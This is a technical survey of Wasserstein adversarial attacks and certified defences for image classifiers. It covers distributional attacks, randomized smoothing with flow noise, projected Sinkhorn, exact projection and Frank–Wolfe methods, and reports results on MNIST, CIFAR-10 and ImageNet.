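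*Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) adds a second budget, which limits how much the attack can change how often each history occurs. The attack first gives more weight to some histories, then chooses the perturbations using the new weights. With a dataset budget alone, an attacker can make one picture more common only by turning other pictures of the same class into it, and the distance they move counts against the budget.

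### Searching first, allocating afterwards

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* separates the search from the allocation altogether. Its Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA) works in two stages:

1. Find support: collect several candidate versions of each picture, including the original.
2. Generate weights: decide how much of each picture's mass to send to each candidate, so that the error rate is as high as possible and the total transport cost stays within the budget.

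The weights come from a linear program, which standard solvers handle exactly. For each candidate, r is 1 if it is misclassified and 0 if it is correctly classified, d is its distance from the original picture, and w is the mass sent to it. The program maximises Σwr subject to Σwdᵖ ≤ εᵖ, with each picture's weights adding up to its original mass. Every solution is a permitted attack, so the resulting error rate is a lower bound on the worst case, and how close it comes depends on the candidates.

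Candidates can come from any attack, but the paper introduces its own search for nearby errors. For each of the highest-scoring wrong classes, the search takes up to 16 steps that raise that class's score relative to the true one. When the network first makes an error, the search repeatedly halves the gap between the last correct point and the first wrong one to get close to the boundary. It keeps the closest error found across all the classes it tries.

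Three ResNet-18 networks had the following accuracies when attacked by WDA with this search. The budget again limited the largest change to a pixel value, to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Limit | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.59% | 65.45% | 52.92% |
| W∞ | 58.54% | 29.94% | 26.80% |
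| W₂ | 25.19% | 4.09% | 2.65% |
| W₁ | 12.89% | 2.03% | 1.30% |

Under W∞ each picture has its own budget, so the linear program has no shared budget to divide, and AutoAttack did slightly better than the new search. Under W₂ the new search gave the lowest accuracy on all three networks. Under W₁ several other sources of candidates did better on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and W-PGD reduced accuracy to zero on both. One likely reason is that the new search moves at most four times the budget away from the original picture, while an attacker with an average budget can move a few pictures further.

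W-PGD alone reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 46.71% under W₂. Using W-PGD to supply candidates for WDA reduced it to 31.42%. Not all of this further drop came from the linear program, because WDA also received the results of W-PGD runs at four times the budget and used halving to find closer errors. Across the four existing attacks tested as sources, the halving alone lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points under W₁ and W₂. Much of the accuracy drop from a good allocation therefore depends on knowing the distances to errors accurately.

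Another recent method, Partial Sinkhorn (Bertolace and colleagues, 2026), attacks under a W₁ budget using entropic regularisation. The regularisation favours transport plans that spread mass over many destinations, and it makes transport problems easier to solve.

### Why the loss should not decide the allocation

The searches in WDA's first stage follow gradients of scores or losses, but its second stage maximises errors directly. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* gives a theoretical reason for maximising errors directly. It proves that a loss ranks classifiers by their worst case in the same order as the error rate, for every dataset and budget, only if the loss has one fixed value for all correct answers in a class and a higher fixed value for all wrong ones. The gap between them must be the same for every class. Cross-entropy and DLR don't meet this condition because they also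 depend on confidence.

Worst average loss and worst error rate can disagree almost as much as possible about which classifier is safer. Suppose a dataset has one picture and two classes, and an attacker can move up to 90% of the picture's probability mass to a point where classifier A is wrong. A's cross-entropy is 0.01 at the original picture and 0.70 at the wrong point, so its worst average loss is 0.631 and its worst error rate is 90%. Classifier B gives the true class a probability of just over one half everywhere, so it never makes an error, but A looks safer by worst average loss because B's loss is always 0.69.

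The paper proves that such pairs exist for every positive budget and every order p, with error rates as close to 100% and 0% as one likes. It also reports a milder case with two existing CIFAR-10 networks, one of which had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy under attack at all three orders tested.

Kumar and colleagues' attack already avoids this problem, because it sets the magnitude from the measured misclassification probability instead of the loss.

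### Training against an average budget

A defender can train a network on the attacks it needs to resist. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) did this for W₂ by training five robust CIFAR-10 networks for up to 20 more epochs. They generated the attacks with the ReDLR loss but updated the networks with cross-entropy, because ReDLR is constant on misclassified images and so provides no gradient for learning from them.

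An average budget is hard to use in training because the right perturbation size for one image depends on all the others, and the network sees only a small batch at a time. The dataset's average gradient length, Υ, was estimated from a 10% sample, and each batch was given a budget in proportion to its own Υ, so batches with steeper gradients received stronger attacks.

Accuracy under a W₂ budget of 8/255 rose by 1.15 to 9.66 percentage points across all five networks. With the same limit on every picture, accuracy rose for the two networks originally trained only on CIFAR-10 and fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three also trained on extra data. All five lost some clean accuracy.

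These gains were measured with W-PGD, the same attack used in training. Two of the starting networks also appear in the WDA experiments. W-PGD with 20 steps reduced their accuracies to 53.16% and 52.14%, while WDA reduced them to 35.17% and 34.73%. The trained versions might lose much of their apparent improvement if they were attacked with WDA.

### Using these methods on a smoothed classifier

The experiments with W-PGD, WBPGD and WDA use networks without smoothing noise, and Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments use linear classifiers, so their accuracy figures can't be compared with a smoothing certificate. Most of the experiments also measure distance by the largest pixel change, while the Gaussian certificate uses ℓ2 distance.

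Much of WDA would carry over to attacks on single-draw smoothing. Each candidate would have a misclassification probability between 0 and 1 instead of a value of 0 or 1, and the program would stay linear. Solving it with Kumar and colleagues' 16 altered versions of each picture as candidates would give the Lagrangian rule with splitting, and would need no extra gradient computations. It could also count the distance each candidate actually moved instead of the largest distance PGD allowed, and so recover budget that the threshold attack treats as used. Halving the gap to the nearest error would not carry over, because a noisy classifier has no point at which the attack begins to succeed.

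Sampling error would need more care, because the program looks for the best of 16 noisy estimates and some will be high by luck. Suppose the error rate is 10% for every version of a picture, so that no attack has any effect. If the attacker measures each version with 100 separate noise draws, the highest of the 16 estimates will still average about 15%. The program could then spend budget on that picture for no gain, and scoring the chosen plan on new draws, as Kumar and colleagues do, would not recover it. Using more draws to estimate the gains would reduce this waste and add little computation, since it takes only forward passes through the network.

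## How does smoothing defend when the budget limits movement of brightness within an image?

An image budget limits how far an attacker can move brightness within one picture, so the defence adds noise that also moves brightness. Levine and Feizi shift random amounts of brightness between neighbouring pixels and take a majority vote of the classifier's predictions on the noisy copies. Because each picture has its own budget, the certificate gives a separate radius for each one, as in Cohen and colleagues' method, rather than a limit on the accuracy lost across a dataset.

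### A row of four pixels

The idea is easiest to follow for a picture that is a single row of pixels, with the brightness scaled to add up to one. Suppose an attacker changes (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.2). For each boundary between neighbouring pixels, the brightness to its left before and after the change determines how much must cross it:

| Boundary | Brightness to its left, before | After | Flow to the right |
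|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pixels 2 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Pixels 3 and 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A negative flow runs to the left. Only these flows produce this change. The first pixel can lose brightness only across the first boundary, so its loss determines the first flow, which in turn determines the next, and so on. The sizes of the flows add up to 0.3, which is also the Wasserstein distance between the two pictures, because every transport plan must carry at least these amounts across the boundaries.

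Levine and Feizi fix a reference picture, such as one with all its brightness in the first pixel, and describe any other picture by the flows that produce it from the reference. With these flows as coordinates, the original picture is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and the altered one is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Their ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences, is again 0.3. In one dimension, an attack with a Wasserstein budget of ρ is therefore the same as an attack on the coordinates with an ℓ1 budget of ρ. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had already proved that smoothing with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, gives a guarantee against ℓ1 attacks.

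The defender never has to calculate the coordinates, because adding noise to one has the same effect as sending that much extra brightness across the boundary. For example, noise of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03 turns the original picture into (0.48, 0.23, 0.16, 0.13). The total stays at one, although a pixel can become negative. The proof allows for this, and Levine and Feizi train the base classifier on pictures with this kind of noise.

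### From flow noise to a certified radius

For Laplace noise with standard deviation σ, the probability density of a noise value z is proportional to exp(−√2|z|/σ). Shifting the noise by v changes this density by a factor of at most exp(√2|v|/σ) at any point. The noise on each flow is independent, so the factors for different flows multiply. An attack that moves the coordinates by a total of ρ can therefore change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most

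exp(√2ρ/σ)

Let p be the probability that the base classifier returns the winning class. After the attack, this probability is at least p · exp(−√2ρ/σ), and the probability of all other classes together is at most (1 − p) · exp(√2ρ/σ). The winning class keeps its lead as long as the first of these is at least as large as the second, which holds for every ρ up to

ρ = σ/(2√2) · ln(p/(1 − p))

With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.325, which is enough to cover the four-pixel attack.

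In two dimensions this formula counts distance in horizontal and vertical steps. Dividing the radius by √2, the most by which the two conventions can differ, gives one that is safe for the straight-line distance in Wong and colleagues' attack:

R = (σ/4) · ln(p/(1 − p))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Laplace noise. Many papers give the scale b = σ/√2 instead, and substituting b for σ in this formula would make the radius too small by a factor of √2.

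### What is lost in two dimensions

A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels but 1,512 boundaries between neighbours, so many sets of flows produce the same change. For example, if four pixels in a square each pass 0.1 of brightness to the next, all the way round, every pixel gains and loses 0.1. The image doesn't change, but the total flow is 0.4.

The smallest total flow still equals the Wasserstein distance if distance is counted in steps between neighbouring pixels, because a long move adds as much to the total as the series of steps it can be split into. For any flow description of the clean picture, there is a description of the altered picture exactly that Wasserstein distance away. Adding noise to any description of the same picture gives the same noisy pictures, so the choice of description doesn't affect the classifier. These two facts are enough for the guarantee to hold.

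But the guarantee is looser than in one dimension. The proof covers any classifier given all the flows, including one that bases its answer on a single flow. In a row of pixels, a network could calculate each flow from the picture. In a 28 × 28 picture, the noise can vary in 1,512 independent ways, and 729 of them are loops that leave the picture unchanged. A network given only the picture therefore cannot recover any individual flow, so the certificate's worst case includes some base classifiers that cannot exist.

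Converting to straight-line distance also loses some of the certified radius. The division by √2 lowers the radius for every attack, even one that moves brightness only along rows or columns and so uses the same amount of budget under both ways of measuring distance.

### How the number of draws caps the radius

To estimate p, Levine and Feizi use 1,000 noise draws to guess the winning class and another 10,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with 95% confidence. For this step, smoothing defences commonly use the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, as Lin and colleagues note. Even if all 10,000 draws return the same class, the bound stays below one:

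p = 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.9997

The logarithm in the radius formula is then about 8.11. With σ = 0.01, no picture can have a certified radius above 0.01/4 × 8.11, or about 0.020, however reliable the network is. Using 100,000 draws would raise this cap only to 0.026, because the radius grows with the logarithm of the number of draws.

### Why not add noise to the pixels?

A simpler defence would add independent Laplace noise to every pixel value. Moving some brightness lowers one pixel and raises another by the same amount, so a Wasserstein budget of ρ allows an ℓ1 change of at most 2ρ in the pixel values. That gives a radius of

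σ/(4√2) · ln(p/(1 − p))

For the same p and σ, this radius is smaller than the one for flow noise by a factor of √2. p also tends to be lower with pixel noise, because pixel noise hides more of the information the network uses.

A network might rely on the total brightness of a patch of k × k pixels, for instance to tell whether part of a digit passes through it. Pixel noise adds k² independent amounts to this total, so the total's variance is k²σ². Flow noise between two pixels inside the patch cancels out, so only the 4k flows across the patch's edges matter, and the variance is 4kσ², which grows with the patch's perimeter instead of its area. For a 10 × 10 patch and σ = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.063 with flow noise and 0.10 with pixel noise.

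The advantage reverses for patches smaller than 4 × 4. A pixel that is not on the image's edge has four boundaries, so flow noise gives it a variance of 4σ², compared with σ² from pixel noise. Flow noise should therefore help most when a network relies on broad shapes. In Levine and Feizi's tests on MNIST digits at σ = 0.01, base classifiers correctly classified 94.95% of individual noisy copies with flow noise and 89.32% with pixel noise. At σ = 0.02, the figures were 79.72% and 67.08%.

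### Certified radii on digits and photographs

The next table gives the majority vote's accuracy on MNIST and the median certified radius. The median certified radius is the largest radius at which at least half of the test pictures have a certificate for the correct class. All radii are measured in straight-line distance.

| σ | Accuracy, flow noise | Median radius, flow noise | Accuracy, pixel noise | Median radius, pixel noise |
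|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.71% | 0.0101 | 98.87% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 97.98% | 0.0132 | 97.44% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 93.99% | 0.0095 | 91.11% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.22% | 0 | 61.44% | 0 |

The best median radius is 0.0132 with flow noise and 0.0062 with pixel noise, a ratio of about 2.1. The formulas account for a factor of √2, and the rest comes from the network performing better under flow noise.

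At σ = 0.005, the median radius for flow noise is exactly the largest that 10,000 draws can certify. So for at least half the pictures, every draw returned the correct class, and only the number of draws limited the radius. The median picture's lower bound on p is about 99.5% at σ = 0.01 and about 87% at σ = 0.02. Doubling the noise doubles the factor in front of the logarithm, but p drops enough that the radius still shrinks.

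These were the first certificates for this kind of attack, and the radii are small. A radius of 0.0132 covers an attacker who moves 1.3% of a picture's brightness by one pixel. Shifting a whole digit by one pixel takes a Wasserstein distance of 1, about 76 times that radius.

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi add flow noise within the red, green and blue channels separately, because the attack doesn't move brightness between them. The best median radius was only 0.000223, with σ = 0.0002 and an accuracy of 77.57%. With σ = 0.00005, accuracy was 87.01% and the median radius was 0.000101, which is again the cap set by the number of draws.

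The CIFAR-10 radius is about 59 times smaller than the MNIST radius. Part of the difference comes from scaling each image's total brightness to one. A CIFAR-10 image divides that total among 3,072 values and an MNIST image among 784, so the average CIFAR-10 value is about a quarter as large. The rest is probably because a network needs finer detail to recognise a photograph than a digit. Undefended CIFAR-10 networks were also much easier to fool within an image budget than undefended MNIST networks.

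Scaling also removes any difference in total brightness, so the guarantee covers a dimmed image only if the defender rescales it before classifying it. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) divided the brightness of MNIST images by 30, which leaves the Wasserstein distance from the originals at zero. A network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the dimmed images.

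### A larger radius from the same votes

The proof above assumes that the winning class loses as much probability as possible while the other classes gain as much as possible. Both cannot happen at once, because the probabilities must still add up to one. To keep the prediction unchanged, it is enough for the other classes together to stay at or below one half:

(1 − p) · exp(√2ρ/σ) ≤ 1/2

For straight-line distance, this gives a radius of

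R = (σ/2) · ln(1/(2(1 − p)))

When p is close to one, this is nearly twice the earlier radius. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) prove that the corresponding ℓ1 radius is the largest possible for Laplace noise when the defender knows only p about the classifier. Their result covers a broad family of noise distributions. If every coordinate receives independent noise from one of them, the ℓ1 radius is the value that a draw falls below with probability p.

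The exact formula raises the published MNIST median from 0.0132 to about 0.023 and the published CIFAR-10 median from 0.000223 to about 0.00038. The cap for σ = 0.01 rises from 0.020 to 0.037. Recalculating these values requires no new training or noise draws, because both formulas use the same lower bound on p. The best MNIST median for pixel noise would also rise, to about 0.011, so the median for flow noise would still be roughly twice as large.

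*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the exact worst case for every attack size, which would also help with single-draw smoothing with flow noise. An attack can multiply the error probability by at most exp(√2ρ/σ) until that probability reaches one half. If the base classifier is wrong on 1% of draws and σ is 0.01, an attack that moves brightness by a straight-line distance of 0.005 can raise the error rate to at most 2.7%.

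Other kinds of noise might work better. Yang and colleagues compared Laplace noise with uniform noise between −λ and λ as defences against ℓ1 changes to pixel values. On CIFAR-10, 59% of predictions were correct and certified at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0 with uniform noise, compared with 39% with Laplace noise. At a radius of 2.0, the figures were 43% and 16%. A defender could add uniform noise to flows in the same way, giving a radius of λ(2p − 1)/√2 for straight-line distance. Whether the advantage carries over depends on how well networks classify pictures with uniform flow noise.

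*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) removes the cap from sampling. Its method splits the range from 0 to 1 at a random point and replaces a pixel value with the midpoint of the side it falls on, instead of adding noise. A small change in the pixel matters only if the splitting point lies between the old value and the new one. The splitting points for different pixels don't have to be independent, so one random number can set them all. Since image files store only 256 brightness levels, the defender can try every case and calculate p exactly. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this gave substantially larger ℓ1 certificates than uniform noise.

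That paper deals with changes to pixel values and treats Wasserstein attacks as a separate problem. Its method would be difficult to apply to flows in two dimensions, because different flows can describe the same picture. Adding noise leads to the same noisy pictures whichever description is used, but replacing flows with midpoints would give results that depend on the description. This problem doesn't arise for a single row of pixels, which has only one description.

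### Certificates without noise

Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, keep the flow coordinates but drop the noise. Flows become a picture when they are multiplied by a fixed matrix and added to the reference picture. Most image networks begin with a step of the same form, so the two steps can be merged into a new first layer. The resulting network is equivalent but takes flows as input, so any existing method for certifying networks against ℓ1 changes gives a Wasserstein certificate. They use FROWN, a program that bounds how far a network's outputs can move when its inputs vary within a given region.

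The certified radii for a three-layer MNIST network with about 98% accuracy were around four times as large as those from smoothing a classifier of comparable accuracy. Using the exact Laplace formula would reduce this ratio to a little over two. Part of the remaining gap could come from a difference in units, since the network's radii are measured in steps and the published smoothing radii are measured in straight-line distance.

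Wegel and colleagues don't claim that their guarantees are better in general, because FROWN's bounds become much worse as networks get deeper, while smoothing certificates don't depend on depth. The comparison on a three-layer network is therefore weak evidence for how the methods would compare on the deep networks used for photographs.

Without noise, the choice of reference picture can also affect the certificate. Wegel and colleagues tried six references on 100 MNIST pictures: two random patterns, two with all the brightness in one pixel, and two actual digits. The average radius was nearly the same for each reference, but the best reference differed from picture to picture. Every reference gives a valid certificate, so a defender can compute several and keep the largest, which improved the results substantially.

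Most flows don't lead to real pictures, because they leave some pixels with negative brightness. Certifying the network's answers for these impossible pictures makes the certified radius smaller than it could be. In an example with a linear classifier, leaving them out made the radius about 1.6 times as large. If the certification method is also exact, the radius equals the true distance to the nearest picture that the network classifies differently. Leaving out impossible pictures takes more computation, because the region to check has a more complicated shape.

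### Signals in one dimension

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a single sequence of values over time, so the four-pixel construction applies to it without loops or conversion between distances. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) tested flow noise on networks that classify ECGs. They report that, with σ = 0.01, certified accuracy reached 100% for radii below 0.01 and then fell until the radius was about 0.1.

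The figures for larger radii may be unreliable, because Wang and colleagues averaged the network's outputs over only 100 noise draws. Even if all 100 draws returned the same class, a 95% confidence bound would support a radius of just 0.012 with the formula they used, or 0.020 with the exact one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the defence had limited success on these signals and suggest designing the flows specifically for time series.

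## How is an attack kept within an image budget, and how long should its steps be?

Under an image budget, the hard part of projected gradient descent (PGD) is the projection, and which step sizes work depends on its accuracy. The first attack of this kind, by Wong and colleagues, used such an inaccurate projection that it often left most of its budget unused. Later attacks are far more effective within the same budget.

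### Projection onto a Wasserstein ball

Suppose an image has two neighbouring pixels with brightness (0.6, 0.4), the image budget is 0.1, and a gradient step changes the brightness to (0.4, 0.7). The result is not allowed, because the total brightness has risen from 1 to 1.1 and the first pixel has lost 0.2, more than the budget allows. The nearest allowed image is (0.5, 0.5), in which 0.1 of the brightness has moved from the first pixel to the second.

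In a larger picture, the attacker has to find a transport plan at the same time as the projected picture. Let x be the original picture, w the picture after the gradient step and ρ the budget. The projection is the picture z that solves

minimise ½‖w − z‖₂² over z and Π

subject to three conditions: the rows of Π add up to x, its columns add up to z, and its cost Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ is at most ρ.

For a 28 × 28 image, Π has 784², or 614,656, entries. The attacker must compute a new projection at every step, and standard solvers are too slow, so Wong and colleagues simplified the problem in two ways.

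The attack lets brightness move only within a 5 × 5 square around each pixel, which leaves at most 25 destinations per pixel. Any image found this way still stays within the full Wasserstein budget. A 3 × 3 square was too restrictive, because the attack could not then push MNIST accuracy below 41% on a network with certified resistance to small pixel changes.

They also added an entropy term to the quantity being minimised:

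½‖w − z‖₂² + κ Σ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ

The second part is lower when the plan spreads brightness over many destinations. The weight κ was 1/1000 for MNIST and 1/3000 for CIFAR-10. With this term, the best plan always has the form

Πᵢⱼ = aᵢ · exp(−λCᵢⱼ) · bⱼ

Here aᵢ is a factor for each source pixel, bⱼ is a factor for each destination, and λ is a price on distance. For an MNIST digit, the attacker now needs only 1,569 numbers. The method, called projected Sinkhorn, repeats three updates until they settle:

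1. Set each aᵢ so that row i of the plan adds up to the original brightness xᵢ.
2. Set each bⱼ so that column j adds up to wⱼ − κ log bⱼ, which is the current value of zⱼ.
3. Raise λ if the plan costs more than the budget, and lower it, but never below zero, if the plan costs less.

The ordinary Sinkhorn algorithm for optimal transport alternates between the first two updates, with the row and column totals fixed in advance. In a projection, the column totals are unknown because they form the image the attacker is looking for. On CIFAR-10, the updates typically converged after 30 to 40 rounds, and each round took about 0.02 seconds for a batch of 100 images.

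### Why the entropy term wastes budget

Wong and colleagues point out that the entropy term can't take the attack outside the ball, because the solution still has to meet every condition. But it can keep the attack far from the edge.

Suppose a plan for an evenly grey picture passes a tenth of each pixel's brightness to its four neighbours. This uses a full budget of 0.1, but away from the picture's edges every pixel receives as much as it gives, so its brightness doesn't change. With κ = 1/1000, the plan lowers the entropy term by about 0.0005, while leaving out a useful shift of 1% of the brightness between two pixels raises the distance term by only 0.0001. The solution can therefore include pointless exchanges instead of the change indicated by the gradient.

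Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, tested projected Sinkhorn on two random 20 × 20 pictures that were 0.797 apart, projecting one onto balls around the other. For a ball of radius 0.5, the exact projection lies at a distance of 0.5, but projected Sinkhorn returned pictures at distances between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on κ. For a ball of radius 1, an exact projection would have left the picture unchanged because it was already inside, but projected Sinkhorn moved it to distances between 0.356 and 0.555. A smaller κ gave better projections but took about 200 rounds instead of 20 to 30, and reducing it further caused numerical errors.

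This inward pull makes short steps useless, since each projection can undo the step before it. Wu and colleagues found that PGD with projected Sinkhorn barely reduced accuracy unless the steps were very long. The algebra of the first step suggests why length helps. For a step of size τ in direction g,

½‖x + τg − z‖₂² = ½‖x − z‖₂² − τ g·(z − x) + a constant

The gradient enters only through the middle term, which grows with the step length τ. Making the step ten times longer therefore shifts the balance between gradient and entropy about as much as making κ ten times smaller, but very long steps make PGD unstable.

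The entropy term may also explain why Wong and colleagues saw their perturbations follow the shapes in the picture. Wu and colleagues attribute this to neighbouring pixels exchanging brightness, which cancels out in even areas but moves brightness from the light side of an edge to the dark side. When Wu and colleagues used little or no entropy, the attack changed only a few scattered pixels.

### Dimming and clipping

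Hu and colleagues found one fault in the definition of the budget and another in how the attack handled pixel limits. The definition ignores total brightness, so their dimmed digits could fool a robust network at a distance of zero. The attack by Wong and colleagues did not exploit this because it restored the original total brightness after projecting. Hu and colleagues changed the definition to require equal total brightness.

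The second fault was clipping. An attack that gathers brightness in one place can push a pixel above its maximum value of 1, and the usual remedy is to cut the value back to 1. This is safe under an ℓ2 limit, because clipping never takes an image further from an original that is itself within range. Under an image budget, clipping can increase the Wasserstein distance, because it removes brightness and the total must then be scaled back to one. If clipping removes 5% of a digit's brightness, rescaling in effect moves that 5% to the digit's other pixels. If the average move is 8 pixels, clipping could add as much as 0.4 to the distance.

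The 2019 attack often used less than half its budget, so clipping rarely pushed its images outside the Wasserstein ball. Stronger attacks end up at the edge of the ball, and when Hu and colleagues combined them with the original projection and clipping, the resulting images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%.

They solve this by including the pixel limit in the projection. No pixel of z may exceed r, the share of the picture's total brightness that one fully white pixel would hold. For a digit with a total brightness of 100, r is 0.01. The limit adds one more number per destination pixel, a penalty on putting brightness there that is zero unless the pixel would exceed r. The updates stop only when the plan is at most 1% over budget and the total brightness is within 1% of the original.

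The extra limit raised the time needed to attack the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes. Starting each projection from the final values of the previous one reduced it to 38 minutes.

### Sign steps and ℓ2 steps

Wong and colleagues took steps that used only the sign of the gradient, raising or lowering every pixel by the same amount. This makes sense when each pixel has its own limit. Under an image budget, how much a move helps the attack depends on the difference between the gradients at its two ends, and keeping only the signs discards most of that difference.

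For example, suppose four pixels in a row have gradients of 0.9, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.8. Moving brightness by one pixel always costs the same, but the effect on the loss varies:

| Move | Rise in loss per unit of brightness | Rise predicted from the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 2 to pixel 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pixel 3 to pixel 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Pixel 4 to pixel 3 | 0.7 | 0 |

With only the signs to go on, the least useful of the three moves looks like the only one worth making.

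Hu and colleagues instead used ℓ2 steps, which keep the gradient's proportions. To compare the two fairly, they scaled each ℓ2 step so that its largest change to any pixel matched that of the sign step.

### The length of a step

Wong and colleagues set their step size in pixel values, where white is 1. They used 0.1, which is about 0.1% of the total brightness of an average MNIST digit, since that total is about 100. Hu and colleagues measure step size as a share of the image's total brightness, the same unit that the transport plan uses. Their step size of 0.06 changes each pixel by at most 6% of the total before projection, a limit about 60 times as large as the earlier one.

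When the budget is small, a step of 0.06 makes the projection converge more slowly without strengthening the attack. A budget of 0.02, for example, lets the attacker move only 2% of the brightness by one pixel. Hu and colleagues therefore use a step of 0.06, or half the budget when the budget is below 0.12.

They also tested several step sizes on an MNIST network that they had trained to resist their own attack:

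| Step size | Run time | Accuracy at a budget of 0.13 | Accuracy at a budget of 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.8 hours | 84% | 49% |
| 0.04 | 2.1 hours | 81% | 42% |
| 0.06 | 2.5 hours | 81% | 41% |
| 0.08 | 3.0 hours | 81% | 41% |

Increasing the step length from 0.02 to 0.04 gave nearly all the benefit. Steps longer than 0.08 caused numerical errors. On CIFAR-10, increasing the step length from 0.02 to 0.08 lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points and raised the run time from 3.7 to 5.0 hours.

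To separate the effects of step length and step type, Hu and colleagues attacked the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks. They report budgets multiplied by the number of pixels, so a scaled radius of 200 is a budget of about 0.26. The network's accuracies were:

| Attack | Scaled radius 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 100% | 94% | 91% | 83% |
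| With longer sign steps | 94% | 88% | 69% | 12% |
| With longer ℓ2 steps | 68% | 39% | 8% | 1% |

Longer steps cause most of the drop in accuracy at a scaled radius of 500, while ℓ2 steps cause most of it at 50 and 100. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, longer steps reduced accuracy at a scaled radius of 200 from 81% to 23%, and adding ℓ2 steps reduced it further to 9%. The comparison doesn't include ℓ2 steps of the original length, so it doesn't show how much they would help on their own.

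The new steps also reduced the average budget needed to fool an undefended MNIST network from 0.460 to 0.135, without increasing run time.

### Projecting exactly

Wu and colleagues removed the entropy term from the projection altogether. Their attack searches over transport plans instead of pictures:

maximise L(column sums of Π) subject to the rows of Π adding up to x and its cost being at most the budget

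The column sums of Π give the attacked image, so raising Πᵢⱼ brightens pixel j. The gradient for that entry is therefore the loss gradient at pixel j. The attacker adds a gradient step to the current plan, which gives a table G that usually breaks the limits, and then looks for the nearest plan that meets them.

Penalizing distance by a factor λ makes this easy. The attacker subtracts λCᵢⱼ from every entry of G, then replaces each row with the nearest row of non-negative numbers that add up to xᵢ. The rows no longer affect one another, so each can be solved quickly and exactly. The attacker searches for the right λ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, moving higher if the resulting plan exceeds the budget and lower if it falls below. This usually gave an accurate answer in 15 rounds, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 each round was five to seven times as fast as a round of projected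 Sinkhorn.

An exact projection doesn't change a plan that already meets the limits, so short steps can make progress. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the best step size was 0.01. Progress was very slow at 0.001 and erratic at 0.1 and 1. These step sizes limit the change to each entry of the plan, so they aren't comparable with Hu and colleagues' 0.06, which limits the change to a pixel.

### Frank–Wolfe attacks

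The Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 technique for optimisation under constraints, avoids projection. At each step the attacker treats the loss as if it rose in a straight line along the current gradient, and finds the allowed plan S with the highest predicted loss. The attacker then moves part of the way towards S:

Π ← (1 − η)Π + ηS

Any mixture of two plans within the budget is also within the budget, so the attack never has to move a plan back into it. Wu and colleagues set the step size η to 2/(t + 1) at step t, so the first step goes all the way to S and the ninth goes a fifth of the way. This schedule worked well without tuning.

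Finding S again comes down to choosing a penalty λ on distance. For a given λ, each pixel's brightness should go wherever the loss gradient minus λ times the distance is highest. However, a tiny change in λ can abruptly change how much brightness moves. Suppose all of a picture's brightness is in one of two neighbouring pixels, moving it to the other would raise the loss by 2, and the budget is 0.5. The best plan moves half the brightness. But all of it should move when λ is below 2, and none when λ is above 2. At exactly 2, both choices score the same, and a tiny rounding error could move everything, which would use twice the budget.

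Wu and colleagues solve this with a small entropy term that divides brightness between choices with nearly equal scores. They scale the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, which makes the entropy term's weight of 1/1000 comparatively small. The same weight has more effect in projected Sinkhorn, where the entropy term is balanced against squared differences between tiny shares of brightness.

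### Results on undefended networks

These are the accuracies of undefended networks that score 98.9% on clean MNIST images and 94.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images. The projected Sinkhorn results use the smallest entropy weight that caused no numerical errors at these budgets.

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.1 | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 0.001 | CIFAR-10, budget 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with projected Sinkhorn | 95.2% | 58.2% | 89.9% | 65.6% |
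| PGD with exact projection | 63.4% | 1.4% | 30.3% | 3.4% |
| Frank–Wolfe | 67.5% | 2.2% | 33.5% | 3.7% |

Frank–Wolfe was slightly weaker than exact projection, but each of its rounds took a third to a half as long. On 100 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 0.005, both methods reduced accuracy from 72% to 7%, while projected Sinkhorn left it at 38.1%.

Wu and colleagues also calculated how far the attacks had actually moved the images. For 100 MNIST digits and a budget of 0.5, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.445 with exact projection, 0.399 with Frank–Wolfe and 0.110 with projected Sinkhorn, the original attack, which therefore left almost four fifths of its budget unused.

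Their attacks ignore the pixel limit until the end, then correct the image with a slower projection. Before this correction, some pixels reached four times the maximum brightness. The correction weakened the attack considerably on MNIST, where many pixels are already white. At a budget of 0.1, it raised accuracy from 42.6% to 63.4%.

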